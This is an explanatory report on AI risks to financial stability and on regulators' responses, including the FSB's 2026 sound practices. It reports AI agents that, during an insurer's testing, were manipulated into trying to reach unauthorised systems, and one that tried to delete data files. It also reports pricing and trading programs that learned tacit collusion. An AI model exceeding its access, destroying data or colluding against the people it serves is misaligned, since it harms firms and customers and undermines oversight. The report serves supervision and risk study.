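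The FSB had better evidence that AI systems can learn to *collude*, or keep prices favourable to themselves by avoiding competition. This can happen without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week by charging a high price, and one could earn 15 by undercutting the other for a week. If the rival responds with a three-week price war in which each earns 4 a week, the seller that undercut makes 27 over the four weeks instead of 40. Each seller therefore earns more by keeping its price high, as long as it expects the other to retaliate.

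Two of the studies the FSB cited used simulations to test whether software discovers such strategies by itself. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, let pricing programs compete repeatedly. The programs began with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They could see past prices but could not communicate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

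Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in a simulated securities market where AI traders had private information about an asset. A trader who buys heavily on that information pushes the price up and reduces the others' profits, so all of them gain if each holds back. The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could detect a rival's aggressive trading from the price and punish it by trading aggressively too. When there was too much random trading for this, the programs sometimes lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck and wrongly stopped making them permanently. They all made this mistake because they learned in the same way, and all of them profited from it.

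Collusion of this kind would make prices less informative and trading more expensive for other investors for as long as it lasted, but on its own it is unlikely to cause a crisis. The programs learned over a very large number of rounds in artificial markets much more stable than real ones. Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In a study of German petrol stations that the FSB also cited, Assad and colleagues found that in places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.

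Regulators would struggle to detect such behaviour, because firms may exchange no messages and have no intention to collude. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities "remains challenging". Its overview of how authorities monitor AI covered the four main vulnerabilities but had no entry for misalignment.

### Longer-term risks and a fall in asset prices

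The FSB also considered slower changes. Large firms might gain most from AI because they can afford to build their own systems, or cheap tools might help small firms catch up. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might default on their loans. If banks come to depend on AI, an electricity shortage could disrupt them. The FSB put AI's share of global energy consumption at about 1% in 2024 and expected it to grow. It left these subjects out of its 2025 report because their implications for financial stability remained unclear.

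The list did not include a danger that Bailey stressed in August 2026, a disorderly fall in the price of shares and other assets. AI matters here as an investment, whether or not any bank uses it. According to a Financial Stability Board press release (2026), he considered asset prices stretched, particularly for AI-related investments. He was also worried about government debt and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that Bailey's October letter again listed government bonds, private credit and AI among the main risks.

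Bailey argued that *leverage*, or investing with borrowed money, could make a fall much worse. He pointed to leveraged exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. Suppose such a fund promises twice the market's daily return. With $100 of its investors' money, it takes a position worth $200. If the market falls by 10%, the position drops to $180 and the investors' money to $80. To restore the two-to-one ratio, the fund must cut its position to $160, so it sells $20 of shares into a falling market. When many funds do this on the same day, they push prices down further.

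AI companies and the large cloud providers also invest in one another, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) notes in its summary of the August letter. A cloud provider may own part of an AI company that is also one of its biggest customers. If the AI company runs into trouble, the provider's investment loses value, its sales drop, and its own shares fall.

Bailey warned that a large shock, or several shocks together, could trigger more than one of these vulnerabilities at once. For example, a serious cyber attack on a cloud provider could interrupt services at the banks that rely on it and lower the price of shares that leveraged funds would then have to sell.

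## What did the report recommend, and what has been done since?

The FSB's 2024 report ended with three recommendations for the FSB itself, national authorities and the standard-setting bodies (the international committees that write rules for banking, securities, insurance and payments). None were addressed to banks or AI companies. The report said that these authorities and bodies "may wish to" close the gaps in their data on how financial firms use AI, check whether existing rules deal adequately with the vulnerabilities it had identified, and improve their own ability to supervise AI by sharing experience across borders and sectors and by using AI tools themselves.

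The report's phrase "may wish to" is weak even for the FSB, whose decisions are not binding. One reason for caution was that an authority can hardly write a good rule about a model without knowing which banks depend on it. But collecting that data takes years, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

### Does AI need its own rules?

Most financial regulation is *technology-neutral*, meaning it applies whatever tools a firm uses. A bank must control the risk of its credit model whether the model is a spreadsheet or a neural network. In its June 2026 consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) still described technology neutrality as the approach that it and the standard-setters favour.

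One argument for neutral rules is that AI is hard to define. Under a rule that applied only to AI, two lenders with equally inaccurate credit models could have different duties because one model fell just inside the definition. Firms would also have a reason to avoid calling their software AI. Neutral rules also last longer. American supervisors weren't thinking of chatbots when they wrote their 2011 guidance on models, but its basic principle that someone independent should test a model makes sense for chatbots too.

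The main argument against general rules is that firms may not know how to comply with them. Suppose a bank must understand its models well enough to challenge their results. For a credit scorecard with ten inputs, what that involves is fairly clear. For a language model, a cautious bank may conclude that it cannot comply and give up a useful tool, while a bolder one may write a thin justification and go ahead. Neither finds out whether it was right until a supervisor inspects it. In September 2025, staff of the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors around the world, made a similar point about explainability, arguing that existing guidelines on model risk are difficult to meet with complex AI models. They suggested letting banks accept less explainability in return for better performance if they manage the resulting risks.

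Neutral rules also tend to apply to one firm at a time, so every bank in a country could validate its model properly and still be using the same model as all the others.

Guidance written specifically for AI can also fall behind the technology. Two months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published its draft practices and acknowledged in the press release that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help. The most workable arrangement is probably to keep the legal duties general and revise the guidance on them often. That requires supervisors with the data and skills to follow the technology closely.

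### What the authorities can see

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to examine how authorities could monitor AI. For its October 2025 follow-up, the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, most commonly by sending questionnaires to firms. Most of this data collection was voluntary for firms and typically ad hoc, although some authorities had established annual or biannual reporting. Definitions of AI varied widely, and a few authorities had no specific definition. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published aggregate results.

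Irregular surveys can miss fast changes, and surveys that use different definitions cannot be combined into a global picture. The authorities complained to the FSB about the lack of agreed definitions, the cost of monitoring, and the difficulty of judging which AI services are critical.

Financial authorities knew much less about AI-related vulnerabilities than about AI adoption. Many asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how important it was to the business. Many also collected reports of cyber incidents, but attacks involving AI may be hard to distinguish from other attacks in those reports.

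The largest gap was in data on market correlation, which few authorities collected. Some of those that did asked firms to rank the risk of herding and shared models against other risks from AI. The answers have limited value because a bank usually doesn't know which models its competitors use.

The FSB proposed two kinds of indicator for monitoring AI in finance. A *direct indicator* measures AI use or dependence, such as the number of AI applications a bank runs or the share it considers critical. A *proxy indicator* provides indirect evidence, such as the number of AI patents financial firms file or the number of AI specialists they advertise for. Proxies are cheap to collect and don't require authorities to ask firms for data, but they can mislead. For example, a bank that builds its own fraud detector advertises for engineers, while a bank that rents one may hire nobody. Job postings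 could therefore make the second bank look like the smaller user of AI, even though it depends more on outside suppliers.

Supervisors could measure correlation by adapting a method they already use for banks' capital models, in which they give several banks the same imaginary portfolio and compare the risk estimates. They could give trading or credit models from many firms the same set of cases and measure how often the models make the same mistakes. This would be more expensive than a questionnaire, and firms might object to revealing how their models behave, but it would measure the correlation that the FSB is worried about.

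Some authorities told the FSB they were considering whether they needed to collect data on AI separately. The FSB encouraged national authorities to share data with other authorities in their own countries. It gave itself and the standard-setters the task of working towards more closely aligned definitions and indicators "where feasible".

### Twelve practices for firms

In 2026 the FSB moved from advising authorities to advising firms. It published 12 draft "sound practices" on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final practices, which fall into three groups.

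| Practices | Subject | What firms should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Governance of the whole firm | Set a strategy at board level, make named people responsible, include AI in risk management and keep adapting |
| 5–10 | The life of each AI application | Assess its risks, choose a suitable model, look after the data, understand and test the results, and keep people in control |
| 11–12 | Cyber security and suppliers | Prepare for AI-related attacks and manage dependence on outside providers |

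Suppose an insurer wants to use a supplier's language model to assess claims. Under the draft, the insurer would first rate how important and risky this use is, because the rating determines how much testing and supervision the model needs. It would then ask whether a simpler model that people can explain would work. If the supplier will not disclose enough about the model, the insurer should add *compensating controls*, such as extra testing before launch, closer human supervision or a trial on low-risk claims. If no such control reduces the risk to a level the insurer accepts, it may decide not to use the model.

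The governance practices partly address "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without permission. An employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot, for example, creates a risk that the firm has no record of.

On cyber security, the Financial Stability Board advised firms to install patches "promptly but securely" and to consider whether they can keep up if AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Where no patch is ready, a firm can block known ways of exploiting the flaw. The FSB also wanted firms to rehearse AI-related attacks. It cited a British industry group whose scenario library now includes an attacker who uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create fake staff accounts and commit large-scale theft and fraud.

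The practices are voluntary. The FSB called them a "menu" and said it did not intend them as an international standard. Small firms can use only the relevant parts, and firms that adopt the practices must still obey local law. However, the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to consult them. If supervisors came to judge firms against the practices, a large bank that ignored them would have to justify that decision after an accident, even though it had broken no rule.

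The practices address some of the FSB's four vulnerabilities much better than others. A firm can test its own models, improve its defences and record which suppliers it depends on, but it can do little about those suppliers' market share. The draft mentions correlated behaviour as a risk of relying on common models and data, but none of the 12 practices is specifically about it. This is understandable in a guide for individual firms, but it leaves the problem to the authorities, few of which were monitoring it.

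### Keeping control of AI agents

The FSB gave particular attention to agentic AI because an agent can act as well as advise. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. If it has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 300-step task is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Someone who checks only the final result may miss the error, but checking every step removes most of the benefit of using an agent.

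The draft therefore describes several forms of human oversight for different situations. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves every decision, which suits cases such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. With a *human on the loop*, the system works alone and a person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong, such as when a customer becomes frustrated with a chatbot. With a *human in command*, people decide how much freedom the system has and set its limits, but do not monitor each decision. The FSB intended this form for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

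Because nobody checks every action an agent takes, firms have to rely heavily on limiting what it can do. The FSB suggested giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs for its task. Firms could also prohibit some actions, keep agents away from payment systems unless a person carries out the payment, and require two approvals for transactions above a certain value. They should record what an agent did and which databases it opened, since an agent that reads more customer files than its task requires may be going wrong.

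The FSB also warned that human approval can become a formality. If a reviewer approves 500 recommendations in a row without changing any, the agent's recommendations may all be good, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. The FSB recommended investigating such patterns. One way would be to add a few deliberately wrong recommendations and see whether the reviewer catches them.

A large life insurer's experience, which DIGIT reports from the final version, is evidence for these precautions. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this before it could do any harm, which supports the case for testing. However, one firm's experience does not show how often agents in use would do the same.

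### Objections and further work

The Financial Stability Board (2026) lists responses to the consultation from insurers, AI specialists, private individuals, and banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, supported the project but wanted the FSB to keep to broad principles and technology-neutral language (GFMA, 2026). This preference is unsurprising, since its members would have to follow any detailed checklist that supervisors adopted, but it is also consistent with the FSB's stated approach.

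Other respondents thought the draft was too favorable to AI. The consultancy RGP, in its *Response to Consultation*, found the discussion of risks "far thinner than the benefits discussion" because detailed case studies supported the benefits, while the risks were mostly general bullet points. The draft partly supports this criticism. For example, it reports that one insurer cut the time for a preliminary assessment from at least a day to about 45 seconds, but it gives no comparable figures for what AI failures have cost. Firms are more willing to tell a regulator about their successes than their failures.

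Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the practices comprehensive and generally clear. It objected that the FSB had left out the wider economy, including the weight of AI companies in share indices and the possibility that spending on AI crowds out other lending and investment. It accepted that practices for individual firms could not solve these problems.

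In the final version, the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, DIGIT reports. The practices remained voluntary.

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, presented the final practices to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter on 12 October 2026, before their meeting in Bangkok. Basar reports that safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027 because the technology is developing quickly. The letter also introduced a consultation on modernising financial regulation and supervision, aimed at making them more efficient and focused on risk.

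### The BIS and the standard-setters

The international bodies for particular sectors have mostly explained how existing principles apply to AI. The BIS's Financial Stability Institute reviewed regulation around the world in December 2024 and concluded that existing rules already covered many of the risks, but that more guidance was needed in some areas, including governance, staff expertise, model risk, data and dependence on outside suppliers.

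The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, examined the risks of generative AI in a May 2024 report on the digitalisation of finance, six months before the FSB's report. Its most relevant later work was a 2025 set of principles on third-party risk. These cover suppliers of all kinds, so they apply to AI providers without defining AI.

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a report in March 2025 on the uses, risks and challenges of AI in capital markets. In May 2026 it published a toolkit for supervisors, which is closer than the earlier report to what the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called for in its third recommendation. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) issued a paper on supervising AI in July 2025. The paper explained how the IAIS's existing core principles apply when an insurer uses AI, and set no new requirements.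 The FSB noted that the IAIS was also collecting data on AI for its annual report on the global insurance market.

These bodies depend on national authorities to put their work into practice, because they cannot fine a bank or inspect a cloud company themselves.

### What national authorities require

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is not specific to AI and has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors oversee technology companies that the financial sector depends on. In November 2025 they designated 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover,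 for up to six months.

Under DORA, a supplier can decline to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using that supplier. Such an order would be hard to impose in the case of a large cloud provider, because it could itself cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. DORA's list of critical suppliers also included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, DORA shows that technology-neutral rules need not be weak, and it covers much of the infrastructure on which AI models run.

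Britain has similar powers but was slower to use them. Since January 2025, British regulators have been able to supervise critical suppliers directly, but only once the Treasury designates them. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published a paper on AI and financial stability, which focused on the use of AI in core financial decisions, trading and cyber attacks, and on firms' dependence on AI suppliers. The committee promised further monitoring but placed no obligations on firms. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach.

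The committee asked for stress tests designed around AI, in which firms would work out how they would cope with an imagined shock. If every large bank had to plan for losing the same model for two days, regulators would learn from all of them at once which services depend on it. The committee also wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give firms practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA added a section on frontier AI to its web page on operational resilience in June, according to Mondaq (2026). In October it published examples of practice, which can clarify existing duties but do not create new ones.

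In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters and apply controls to match. Breaking a guideline in Singapore is not an offence, but the authority can count it against a firm when assessing the firm's risk. The proposal has much in common with the FSB's later practices, and the authority's deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, led the FSB group that worked on those practices.

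In the United States, the emphasis has been on removing obstacles to adoption. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. There is a good case for this, since a tool that summarises meeting notes does not need the same scrutiny as one that approves loans. But supervisors would need to be able to tell which uses are low-risk, and a use that is harmless at one bank may pose a serious risk if every bank relies on the same supplier for it. Bowman also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the 12 practices, which the FSB produced for the American presidency of the G20. American priorities may have influenced the tone of the practices, but the FSB could not have made them binding under any presidency.
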